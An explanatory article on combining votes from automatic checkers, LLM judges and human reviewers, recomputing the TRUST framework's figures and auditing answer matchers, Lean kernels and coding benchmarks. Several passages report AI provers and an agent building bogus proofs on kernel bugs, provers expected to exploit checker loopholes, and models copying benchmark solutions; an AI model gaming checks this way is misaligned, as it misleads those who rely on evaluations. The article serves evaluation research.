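# Error Rates of Automatic Checkers, LLM Judges and Human Reviewers in Combining AI Evaluation Votes

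## How error rates turn votes into a verdict

### Equal votes

The oldest result on accuracy by voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns voters who face a yes-or-no question with one right answer, where each voter is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half and the voters err independently, a majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right climbs towards certainty as more voters join. If p is below one half, the chance sinks towards zero. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the exact value for an odd number N of voters. It is the sum, over every h from (N+1)/2 up to N, of the probability that exactly h voters are right:

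P(majority right) = Σ C(N,h) · p^h · (1−p)^(N−h)

Here C(N,h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. In AI evaluation, the voters are auditors that vote on whether an item, such as an answer or a reasoning step, is correct. An auditor can be a deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input), an LLM judge (a large language model asked to assess the item) or a human reviewer. An auditor's p is one minus its error rate.

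The theorem assumes that voters are independent and equally competent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real voters rarely satisfy either assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but shared evidence, shared concepts or a hot room can still lead them all to the same mistake. A later section covers auditors that share mistakes. The usual fix is to assume only conditional independence, meaning that votes are independent given the true answer. Each auditor must then be right more than half the time on correct items and also on incorrect ones.

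Equal competence matters just as much. Suppose an LLM judge with a 5 percent error rate votes alongside two human reviewers, each with a 30 percent error rate, and all three votes count equally. The majority is right 88.9 percent of the time, while the LLM alone is right 95 percent of the time.

Those two error rates come from TRUST, a framework for auditing the reasoning of language models. It splits a model's reasoning trace into steps, sends them to a network of paid auditors and records the verdicts on a blockchain. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) assume an error rate of 0 for deterministic programs, about 5 percent for LLM judges and about 30 percent for human reviewers. They also assume that adversaries who always vote wrongly hold up to 10 percent of the human seats. A longer account by the same group, *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how larger committees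 help. For k auditors with error rate e and no adversaries, it bounds the chance of a wrong majority by exp(−2k(0.5−e)²). The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its mean.

At a 30 percent error rate, the bound is 0.57 for 7 auditors and 0.19 for 21. Both figures are valid upper limits but poor estimates of the majority's error rate. An error rate of 0.57 would be worse than a coin flip, even though a single auditor errs only 30 percent of the time. Condorcet's sum gives the actual values. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves a tighter bound for optimally weighted panels of LLM judges. When auditors are equally good, the optimal panel is a plain majority, so the tighter bound applies to majority votes too.

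| Auditors, each wrong 30% of the time | Exact chance of a wrong majority | Hoeffding ceiling | Li's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.126 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 21 | 0.026 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The mathematics of committees is more favorable to human reviewers than TRUST's illustration suggests. That illustration uses a simple majority, but TRUST itself does not.

### TRUST's three layers

Huang and colleagues analyse the vote at three levels.

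The lowest level is the seat, which is one auditor's place on one item. The auditor votes pass or fail. Auditors first publish a scrambled version of their vote and reveal the vote itself later, so nobody can wait and copy the majority.

Next comes the item, which TRUST calls a segment. An item with k seats passes if at least q of them vote for it, where the quorum q is 0.66·k rounded up. With error rate e and a share ρ of adversaries, the probability that a correct item passes is

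p = Σₘ C(k,m) ρᵐ (1−ρ)^(k−m) · Σ_{c≥q} C(k−m,c) (1−e)^c e^(k−m−c)

The outer sum runs over the number m of adversaries who hold seats, and the inner sum runs over the number c of honest seats that vote correctly. A seat votes correctly only if its holder is both honest and right, which has probability (1−ρ)(1−e). The double sum therefore simplifies to Condorcet's sum, with p replaced by (1−ρ)(1−e) and the sum starting at q.

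The top level is the whole trace. Each item s has a weight w_s, and the trace passes if the total weight W of its passed items is at least a fraction β of the weight of all items.

Two features are easy to miss. One is that every item goes to a single primary auditor type. The item formula has room for one error rate and one adversary share, so programs, LLM judges and humans meet only in the sum W, as verdicts on different items. In this mathematics an LLM and a human never vote against each other on the same step. (The prompt that assigns auditors does name secondary auditors for some steps, but the formulas leave them out.)

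The other is that the actual protocol weights votes by each auditor's stake (the digital tokens it has put up as a deposit), whereas the formula weights all votes equally. The two methods match only when stakes are equal. The size of a stake is not a direct measure of how often its owner is wrong, yet an auditor with 35 percent of an item's stake can block it alone.

### The worked example, recomputed

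Huang and colleagues apply the item formula to human reviewers, with 5 seats, a quorum of 4, a 30 percent error rate and 10 percent adversaries. They report a pass probability of about 0.847 for a correct item.

The formula gives 0.391, not the printed 0.847. Each seat votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the chance that at least four of five do so is 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ = 0.391. A correct item therefore fails about six times in ten. No nearby reading of the parameters gives 0.847 either. The result is 0.528 without adversaries, and 0.837 without adversaries and with a simple majority. The printed number matches ln(0.7/0.3), the weight that a human vote receives further down, and my guess is that it got into the example that way.

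Each seat passes a wrong item with probability 0.37, so at least four of the five do so with probability 0.066. This strict panel lets through few wrong items but also rejects most correct ones. Calling it "84.7 percent reliable" misstates its accuracy on both kinds of item.

Adding seats does not fix this. Condorcet's theorem works because the share of correct votes settles at p as the panel grows, and a majority rule needs that share to exceed one half. TRUST's rule needs it to exceed 0.66, but the expected share is 0.63. Rounding makes the pass probability uneven for small panels (it is 0.487 with seven seats and a quorum of five), but it eventually falls to about 0.30 with 100 seats and about 0.03 with 1,000. Without adversaries the expected share is 0.70, which is so close to the threshold that a panel of 21 honest reviewers still rejects a correct item 28 percent of the time. With 30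 percent malicious auditors, a share described as tolerable in both papers, a correct item passes a five-seat human panel with probability 0.175.

The LLM panels are much more reliable, provided each judge's error rate really is 5 percent. A panel of five then passes a correct item with probability 0.977 and a wrong one with probability about 3 in 100,000.

TRUST pays reviewers for agreeing with the consensus and may fine those who disagree. Huang and colleagues calculate an honest reviewer's earnings as if the consensus were always right. If the consensus is instead the panel's verdict, a human who votes pass on a correct item matches it 53 percent of the time, while one who wrongly votes fail matches it 84 percent of the time. On such items, the reputation score would favor reviewers who vote incorrectly, although it is supposed to track accuracy.

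### From items to the whole trace

The harm from the corrected figure depends on how the items are combined. As a test case, take an example from Huang and colleagues, in which a correct solution to a word problem about a class election is split into 13 items. Programs check seven items, LLM judges check four, and humans check two. Suppose all items weigh the same, the LLM items also get five seats each, and errors are independent.

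Both papers claim accuracy above 99.99 percent for a trace threshold β between 0.55 and 0.75. At β = 0.75, this trace passes if at least 10 of its 13 items pass. With the printed value of 0.847 for human items, the trace has a 0.00008 probability of failing by mistake, which agrees with the claim. With 0.391 instead, that probability rises to 0.0011, and accuracy on correct traces drops to 99.89 percent. At β = 0.55, accuracy stays above 99.99 percent even with 0.391.

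The result is mild only because the share of human items is small. If human items carry more than about 41 percent of the weight and programs check the rest, the expected total falls below 0.75 of the maximum, and a long correct trace will usually fail.

However, a forgiving threshold also passes traces that contain errors. If one of the LLM items in the 13-item trace is wrong, the LLM panel will almost certainly catch it, but the trace will still pass 97 percent of the time because three failed items are allowed. When each step of an argument depends on the one before, this is close to not auditing it at all.

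Huang and colleagues close this gap by counting a trace as valid only if every item passes on its critical path, the chain of steps from the goal to the final answer. In the election problem, this chain has two items for humans, two for LLM judges and two for programs. The probability that all six pass is 0.391² × 0.977² = 0.146. With the printed 0.847 in place of 0.391, it would be 0.685. Under TRUST's own error rates, a sound solution to a school arithmetic problem therefore passes its first audit about one time in seven. When it fails, the system sends the rejected steps back for the model to redo.

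The accuracies that Huang and colleagues measured, rather than derived, are also far below 99.99 percent. On 200 annotated reasoning samples, TRUST agreed with the annotations 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for a simple majority vote of LLM auditors. In a separate experiment on whether auditors favour their own model's reasoning, TRUST's accuracy was 34.1 percent.

### The safety theorem

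The main theorem in both papers has a separate problem. It guarantees that, over a period T in which traces arrive at rate λ, the chance that any correct trace fails stays below a chosen target ε, provided the expected pass total μ exceeds the threshold by enough:

μ − βΣw ≥ √( ½ · σ² · ln(λT/ε) )

The proof cites Hoeffding's inequality, which for this sum reads

P(W < μ − a) ≤ exp(−2a² / Σw²)

The denominator should be the sum of the squared weights, but the theorem uses σ², the variance of W, which equals Σw²p(1−p). The preceding proposition has the correct denominator, so this looks like a slip of notation, though not a harmless one. Since p(1−p) is never more than one quarter, the variance is at most a quarter of the correct denominator, and the exponent is at least four times too large.

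The 13-item trace shows why. With β = 0.75, a target ε of 1 percent and 1,440 arrivals a day, the count Huang and colleagues use in their numerical examples, the expected pass total is 11.69 and the threshold is 9.75, a gap of 1.94. The theorem uses the variance, 0.56, as its denominator and so requires a gap of 1.83. The condition holds, so the chance of any false failure during the day should be at most 1 percent. But each trace fails with probability 0.0011, so the expected number of failures is 1.6 a day, and the chance of at least one is about 80 percent. With the correct denominator, 13, the theorem would require a gap of 8.8, and β would have to be below 0.23.

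For traces of this length nobody needs the inequality. A computer can add up the exact probabilities in an instant.

### Weighing unequal auditors on the same item

TRUST avoids the question of what to do when an LLM judge passes an item and three humans fail it. Most evaluation teams have to decide, and the answer is clear if they know the error rates.

The answer follows from Bayes' theorem. Let π be the base rate, the share of items that are in fact correct. Before any vote, the odds that an item is correct are π/(1−π). Each vote multiplies these odds by a ratio: how likely that vote is on a correct item, divided by how likely it is on a wrong one. Conditional independence is what permits the multiplication. For an auditor who is wrong at the same rate e on correct and on wrong items, a pass multiplies the odds by (1−e)/e and a fail divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns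 the product into a sum:

ln(odds that the item is correct) = ln(π/(1−π)) + Σ w over the passes − Σ w over the fails, with w = ln((1−e)/e)

If the total is positive, the item is more likely correct than not, so the best verdict is to pass it. No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the more likely answer for every pattern of votes. The quantity w is the auditor's log-odds weight.

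Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, brought the rule into economics. Shapley and Grofman, who reached it independently, report that engineers already had the mathematics from 1960s work on pattern recognition and automata. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability*, state the rule without logarithms: the winning side is the one with the larger product of its voters' odds of being right.

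In a five-member example from Shapley and Grofman, two members are right 90 percent of the time and three are right 60 percent of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than one of the better members alone, but a vote with log-odds weights is right 92.7 percent of the time. Under the weighted vote, the two stronger members decide when they agree, and a majority of the three weaker ones decides when they don't. Many other sets of weights would produce the same verdicts, because the result depends only on which groups of voters can outvote which others. (For the same reason, it makes no difference that Shapley and Grofman label their logarithms natural when the values are base 10.) Log-odds weights are special because each depends only on one voter's accuracy, so a voter keeps the same weight on every panel.

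With TRUST's rates the weights are:

- LLM judge, 5 percent error: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- human reviewer, 30 percent error: ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

Three human reviewers have a combined weight of 2.54 and four have 3.39, so one LLM judge outvotes three of them but not four. If correct and wrong items are equally common, an item that the LLM passes has a 0.60 probability of being correct when three humans fail it, and 0.39 when four do. Both decisions are close, which a system that reports only "pass" or "fail" does not show.

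An auditor who is wrong exactly half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often has a negative weight. Li points out that an auditor with a negative weight is still useful, because flipping the votes of someone who is right 30 percent of the time gives as much information as the votes of someone who is right 70 percent of the time.

If a deterministic program has e = 0, its weight is ln(1/0), which is infinite. A single fail from it sends the odds to zero, and a single pass makes the item certainly correct, however anyone else votes. If two such programs disagree, the formula gives zero times infinity, which is undefined, because two programs that never err cannot disagree. With any error rate above zero, the weight is finite, and enough opposing votes can overrule the program. At one error in a thousand, the weight is 6.91, enough to outvote eight of TRUST's human reviewers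 but not nine.

### When a pass and a fail weigh differently

Everything so far has used one error rate per auditor. Real auditors have two: the false accept rate a, the share of wrong items they pass, and the false reject rate r, the share of correct items they fail. The same derivation then gives each vote its own weight:

- a pass adds ln((1−r)/a)
- a fail subtracts ln((1−a)/r)

The overall error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the base rate: e = π·r + (1−π)·a. Auditors with different values of r and a can therefore have the same e. Suppose an LLM judge fails 2 percent of correct items and passes 17 percent of wrong ones, on material where 80 percent of items are correct. Its error rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 5 percent, the same as TRUST's, but its pass weighs only 1.75 and its fail weighs 3.73. If the count leaves out the base rate, its pass outvotes two human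 reviewers and its fail outvotes four. On material where only half the items are correct, the same judge has an error rate of 9.5 percent.

The extreme case is an auditor who passes everything. Huang and colleagues worry about such "rubber-stamp" auditors and put the base rate of correct steps at 70 to 85 percent. At 70 percent, a rubber stamp has an error rate of 30 percent, the same as the honest human in TRUST, so the single-rate formula gives both votes a weight of 0.85. But the rubber stamp has a false accept rate of 1 and a false reject rate of 0, so the correct weight of its pass is ln(1/1) = 0.

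Separate error rates for correct and incorrect work also describe many automatic checkers better than a single rate does. If a test suite never fails a correct program but passes a fifth of the incorrect ones, its fail vote is a veto, while its pass vote has a weight of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, less than that of two human votes.

The base rate also affects the verdict directly. At a base rate of 80 percent correct, the term ln(π/(1−π)) is 1.39, equivalent to 1.6 human pass votes. The symmetric 5 percent judge's pass and fail votes therefore no longer count equally, since a pass now outvotes five humans and a fail outvotes only one. Shapley and Grofman describe this as a special majority, where the weights stay the same but the threshold for one of the two verdicts changes.

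The relative harm of different mistakes changes the passing threshold in the same way. If passing a wrong item does nine times the harm of failing a correct one, an item should pass only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be correct, so its total must be at least ln 9 ≈ 2.20 instead of just above zero. Nitzan and Paroush extend their result in this way in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, and work out when a simple majority, a single expert or a qualified majority is the best rule. On this view, a two-thirds quorum must be justified by base rates or the relative harm of mistakes. TRUST justifies its quorum using the theory of fault-tolerant computer networks, where the aim is to survive a given number of faulty machines.

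### How far the verdict depends on the rates

The error rates of 5 percent for the LLM judge and 30 percent for each human are round numbers, and the true rates could differ from them by enough to reverse the verdict. In the earlier example of one LLM judge against three humans, with equal false accept and false reject rates and a base rate of one half, the LLM outweighs the humans as long as its error rate is below 7.3 percent. At 10 percent, its weight is 2.20 and the humans outweigh it. If the LLM's error rate stays at 5 percent, the humans outweigh it once their own error rate drops below 27.3 percent.

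The table covers a panel of one LLM judge and three human reviewers, with each human's error rate fixed at 30 percent. If a team assumes the LLM's error rate is 5 percent, the resulting weights let the LLM decide alone. The column for the LLM deciding alone therefore also shows the accuracy of a team that keeps assuming 5 percent, even if the true rate is different.

| True LLM error rate | LLM weight | Humans it outvotes | Accuracy if the LLM always decides | Accuracy with correct weights |
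|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 3 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.816 |
| 32% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.680 | 0.784 |

A modest mistake in the error rate lowers accuracy only slightly, because it flips only close verdicts. When the LLM's error rate is 10 percent, the wrong weights reduce accuracy by one point. A large mistake does more damage. At 32 percent, the LLM's vote is worth less than one human's, so the best policy is to follow the majority of the humans, and the team that trusts the LLM loses ten points.

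The 32 percent error rate comes from an experiment Huang and colleagues ran on 200 annotated samples, in which the most accurate single LLM auditor was right 67.7 percent of the time.

Stated confidence suffers more than the verdicts do. If all four auditors pass an item, the weights for 5 percent put the chance that it is wrong at 0.4 percent. If the LLM's true rate is 32 percent, the chance is 3.6 percent, nearly nine times as high, though the verdict is the same. Anyone who uses the panel's probability to decide which items need a second look will then look at too few. (Li's method draws the weight of a judge with little track record towards zero, which limits this kind of overconfidence. How to learn weights from data comes later.)

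TRUST's own panels are just as sensitive to error rates, even though they never set an LLM's vote against a human's. With five LLM seats and a quorum of four, a correct item passes with probability 0.977 at a 5 percent error rate, 0.919 at 10 percent and 0.487 at 32 percent. On the critical path of the election problem, the chance that a sound solution clears its first audit falls from 15 percent to under 4 percent at the 32 percent error rate.

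## Deterministic checkers and the meaning of zero error

TRUST assigns deterministic programs an error rate of zero, which Huang and colleagues say they achieve "by construction". These programs include language interpreters, proof checkers such as Lean and Coq, computer algebra systems such as SymPy and Mathematica, and static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. Huang and colleagues expect them to handle 60 to 70 percent of all items, at a cent or less per check and in under a tenth of a second. An error in the zero rate would therefore affect more verdicts than an error in either of the other two rates.

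### The case for zero

There are good reasons for the assumption. A program gives the same output for the same input, unaffected by fatigue or favouritism towards any of the models it audits. Its rule is explicit, so someone who doubts a verdict can read the rule and dispute it. Anyone can also rerun the check, and in a network of paid strangers, one honest rerun exposes an auditor who misreports the program's verdict. TRUST accordingly assumes no adversaries among its program seats.

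Programs are also easier to correct than human reviewers, whose occasional lapses have no single fix. A fault in a program persists until somebody finds it, and one repair then removes it for every user.

The same consistency, though, means that voting can't correct a program's mistakes the way five human reviewers can outvote one person's mistake. Every copy of the program makes the same mistakes, so if its true error rate is above zero, adding copies doesn't lower it.

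### Repeatable, correct and relevant

Calling a checker "error-free" combines three claims: that it gives the same verdict every time on the same input, that it implements its rule correctly, and that the rule captures what people want to know about the item. Determinism supports only the first. For example, a checker that compares answers character by character will fail an answer of 0.5 if the reference answer is 1/2. It will do so every time, on every machine in the network, and without any bug in its code, but the verdict is wrong because the two values are equal.

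A deterministic checker is only sure to repeat its verdict if it runs under the same conditions. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four programs that compare mathematical answers. Xin had to use a single version of a parsing library, because behaviour differs between versions, and cut off each comparison after five seconds, a limit that a slow machine exceeds more often. Tests of computer code are even more sensitive to the conditions they run in. A test that reads the clock, calls a server or depends on the order of other tests can pass on one run and fail on the next.

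Rerunning a checker cannot show that its rule is relevant. Huang and colleagues give an example in which two models compute a stroke-risk score for the same patient and both get the correct score of 2. One works through all eight scoring rules. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight and creatinine level, skips a rule, infers high blood pressure from the wrong evidence and merges two rules that it should have applied separately. A program that compares the final score with the correct one passes both. Passing the second model is an error only if the item being checked is the reasoning rather than the score.

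### Arithmetic and computer algebra

Of the deterministic checkers, arithmetic recomputation comes closest to zero error. A program can verify the equation 17 × 23 = 391 by multiplying the numbers again, but this doesn't show whether the problem called for multiplication. Errors can also occur when the program extracts numbers from prose or uses a tolerance to test whether two numbers are equal.

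The closeness rule can make a checker accept wrong answers. One program that Xin audited looks for an exact text match, then compares numbers with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, and finally tries SymPy. Xin gave it answers that were off by one. The program rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then at most one part in 10,000.

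The overall false accept rate in this test was 16 percent because 206 of the 1,287 test answers were that large. The rate depends on the mix of answers, and would be zero on a set of school problems with small answers and 100 percent on national budgets.

Exact arithmetic on huge integers also relies on software that can have bugs. According to Lean's August 2026 release notes, older versions of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, can give wrong results in corner cases. This is not a concern when auditing election word problems.

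Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas rather than numbers, and a pass means that two expressions are equal under the system's rules. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model solves an integral and the program checks the answer by differentiating it. This is a good use of the tool because differentiation is mechanical, unlike much of integration. Comparing two arbitrary expressions is harder, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether they are equal, so a computer algebra system sometimes can't reach an answer.

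In Xin's audit, the program with SymPy returned a verdict on only 87.3 percent of a large set of correct answers in unusual notation. Every verdict it returned was right. It returned no verdict on any of the 634 answers in set or interval notation or any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions.

It is better to record a missing verdict as an abstention and send the item to another auditor. Recording missing verdicts as fails gives this checker a false reject rate of 12.7 percent. Dropping those items from the count gives a rate of zero, although one item in eight has gone unaudited. An abstention carries no weight in the vote unless the checker abstains at different rates on correct and wrong items.

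### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. The user writes a theorem as a formal statement and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A pass certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what the person who set the problem had in mind.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mismatches in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers. They ran automatic checks on 13 released versions, containing about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the fault is mechanically certain, for example because the statement has a counterexample or its assumptions contradict each other. About half of these cases concern axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof,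 so a prover can complete the problem by citing it.

These counts are not an error rate, because several versions are copies or parts of the same collection. FormalMath has 141 definite faults in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 39 problems. The true rate is probably higher, since the automatic checks cannot detect whether a statement has the wrong meaning.

A careless translation into Lean can change a problem without any warning, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers and defines division by zero as 0. Other mistranslations are ordinary slips. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

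Faulty statements can lower or raise provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems whose faults made them unprovable, corrected them by hand and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a collection in which human editors had repaired the weak statements.

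How much this matters for voting depends on who writes the formal statement. If a person has stated the theorem in Lean and checked it, the kernel's verdict is close to the one the person wants. If a language model translates each item as it arrives, most of the risk is in the translation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, describes a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5 percent of the answers that the system passes are correct, and a flawless kernel would not improve that figure.

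The automatic checks in this audit are static analysers, which TRUST assigns an error rate of zero. On ProverBench, a second review by a language model cut their warnings from 427 to 277 without losing a confirmed fault, so roughly a third of the warnings were probably false alarms.

### Bugs in and around the kernel

Errors can also enter through the software that surrounds the kernel. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean's "apply?" command let a proof appear successful without going through ordinary kernel checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits later got Lean 4.33.1 to display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by exploiting a fault in a function that cuts up text (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits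 the margin*, 2026).

Bugs in the kernel itself are more serious, because a proof of "False" (a contradiction) lets a prover derive any theorem at all. In the summer of 2026 Lean's developers fixed at least five faults that made such proofs possible:

- A release on 22 July closed a hole that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's July 2026 release notes, exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator, a stricter tool that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources, was safe.
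- On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, puts the fix one hour after the report. Lean's notes on the fix add that this bug worked against comparator too.
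- A release on 21 August fixed three more. One bug made the kernel's answer to whether two expressions are equal depend on which questions had come before, and an OpenAI agent built two bogus proofs on it. Another let through a proof that also fooled nanoda, an independently written kernel. The third could occur only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

Two of these bugs can even make the program give different verdicts on the same item, depending on the available memory or the order of earlier questions.

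The developers responded well, publishing each fault, releasing fixes quickly and adding checks that would catch similar ones. They also run a public site where anyone can submit an independent kernel and try it on proofs whose correct verdict is already known. One test, Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a false rule about whole numbers, which a kernel will accept if it compares the supplied rules with themselves. According to slides from Lean (2026), using several kernels helps because disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single kernel would catch. This method can still miss mistakes that kernels share, such as the bug that also fooled nanoda. A later section returns to shared mistakes among auditors.

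The false accept rate an evaluation team should assume for a kernel depends on whether anyone is trying to get bad proofs accepted. The kernel bugs needed unusual or specially built inputs, so an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one, and zero is a fair estimate for an up-to-date kernel checking for ordinary errors. But training rewards a prover for any proof that passes, sound or not, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect trained provers to find and exploit whatever loopholes exist. When a strong model gains from a pass, a team should run comparator and at least one independent kernel, and still assume a small positive rate.

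### Matching an answer to a reference

Most automatic scoring of mathematics is simpler than checking a proof. A program extracts the final answer from a model's response, tidies it up and compares it with a reference answer. A pass means that the program recognised the two as equal.

These programs mostly err by failing correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues, a different group from the one behind TRUST, measured this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and collected two model responses per problem, 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. They then ran three popular checkers on one strong model's responses. Precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, was above 0.99 for all three. Recall, the share of correct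 answers that pass, averaged about 0.86, so the checkers failed roughly one correct answer in seven.

Gupta and Joshi put average recall on mathematics at 0.86 to 0.93 in this study, or a false reject rate of 7 to 14 percent. Recall fell to 0.78 on the hardest of the four problem sets and below 0.6 on general science questions. It was also lower for stronger models, because the problems only they can solve tend to have answers that the rules handle badly. A team that tests a checker on last year's model may therefore underestimate its false reject rate on this year's model.

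High precision is weaker evidence for a zero false accept rate than it looks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker passes 90 percent of the correct ones with a precision of 0.99. It then passes 720 correct answers and about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, which is a false accept rate of 3.6 percent. A pass would then have a weight of ln(0.90/0.036) = 3.21, only slightly more than the vote of TRUST's LLM judge.

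*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a second measurement. A model answered more than 250,000 problems four times each, and a checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that were in the right format. Two other language models then judged the rejected responses. Both called 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) correct, and the researchers counted those rejections as mistakes. A manual review of 200 of these responses found one that was wrong.

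The 38.5 percent is a share of rejections, not a false reject rate. The abstract of *TinyV* applies it to all model-generated responses, which overstates the problem. Of about a million responses, at most some 774,000 passed. If that many passed and all were correct, the checker rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10 percent. The true rate is higher if many responses were dropped because of their format. The 38.5 percent is therefore broadly consistent with the lower figures from Huang, Zeng and colleagues.

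Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval against an inequality. Xin's audit shows how trivial the cause can be. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop. Any rejection is then a certain error, and nobody has to judge it. Across 307,420 verdicts, the share of equivalent answers that a program accepted ranged from 53.8 to 95.2 percent:

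| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | spaces and punctuation |
| Exact match, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | no verdict returned |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows show the same library under two settings, one for plain notation and one for LaTeX, the standard markup language for formulas. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures under the LaTeX setting. The two settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of pairs, though about a quarter of those pairs involved notation that the plain setting isn't meant to handle.

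These percentages don't apply directly to real use, because models write unusual variants less often than Xin generated them. They still vary too much to give a single error rate for "a deterministic maths checker", since the rate depends on the program, its version and its configuration. The rate can also be easy to improve. For example, removing a trailing full stop before the comparison takes one line of code.

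### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect matcher is wrong wherever its answer key is wrong. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, it fails correct answers on those items and passes any answer that repeats the mistake. A matcher that also rejects 10 percent of correct answers on the remaining items would reject 14.5 percent of correct answers overall.

The answer keys are often worse than that. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on reasoning steps. They also describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang wanted to train a model on bad data, so they collected answers that a checker had marked wrong. The checker had rejected 16.4 percent of them by mistake, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison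 had failed.

Many measurements of checkers cannot detect errors in the reference answers. In the study by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o decided whether a response agreed with the reference answer. A checker that passes a wrong answer because the reference answer is also wrong therefore counts as correct, and precision stays above 0.99. To find such errors, someone has to solve the problem again without looking at the reference answer.

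### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing a set of tests shows only that the program behaves correctly on those inputs, so the typical error is to pass a program that is wrong on other inputs.

*CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports that the original test sets averaged only 10 tests per problem for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP, another standard set. EvalPlus raised these averages to 784 and 105 by generating new inputs automatically. The original EvalPlus study, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), found that the larger test sets exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the old ones had passed. According to Gupta and Joshi, measured success rates on HumanEval fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent.

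For MBPP, Gupta and Joshi cite a result by Zhang that comes closer to a false accept rate: the original tests pass 15.3 percent of the programs that the extended tests reject. If this is the false accept rate and there are no false rejects, a pass has a weight of ln(1/0.153) = 1.88, a little more than two of TRUST's human votes. But when Zhang inspected such programs, only about half were wrong, which would put the false accept rate nearer 8 percent and the weight near 2.5. The extended tests therefore reject some correct programs, so a team can't treat their verdicts as known answers until somebody has checked them.

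Tests from real software projects reject correct work much more often. SWE-bench Verified, long a leading benchmark for AI coding, gives a model a real bug to fix and then runs the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of those had tests that reject working solutions. Some tests require a particular way of writing the code, and others check functions that aren't in the task description.

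The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 59.4 percent as a share of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had examined only 27.6 percent of the tasks, which it picked because models failed them. OpenAI therefore found bad tests in at least about 16 percent of all tasks (0.276 × 0.594). The best models at the time passed 80.9 percent of tasks and failed 19.1 percent, so bad tests could account for most of their failures.

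OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but it soon withdrew that endorsement too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the audit that led to the withdrawal. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80 percent, it must be passing some of the broken ones. This can happen because broken tests still accept some solutions, and some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records.

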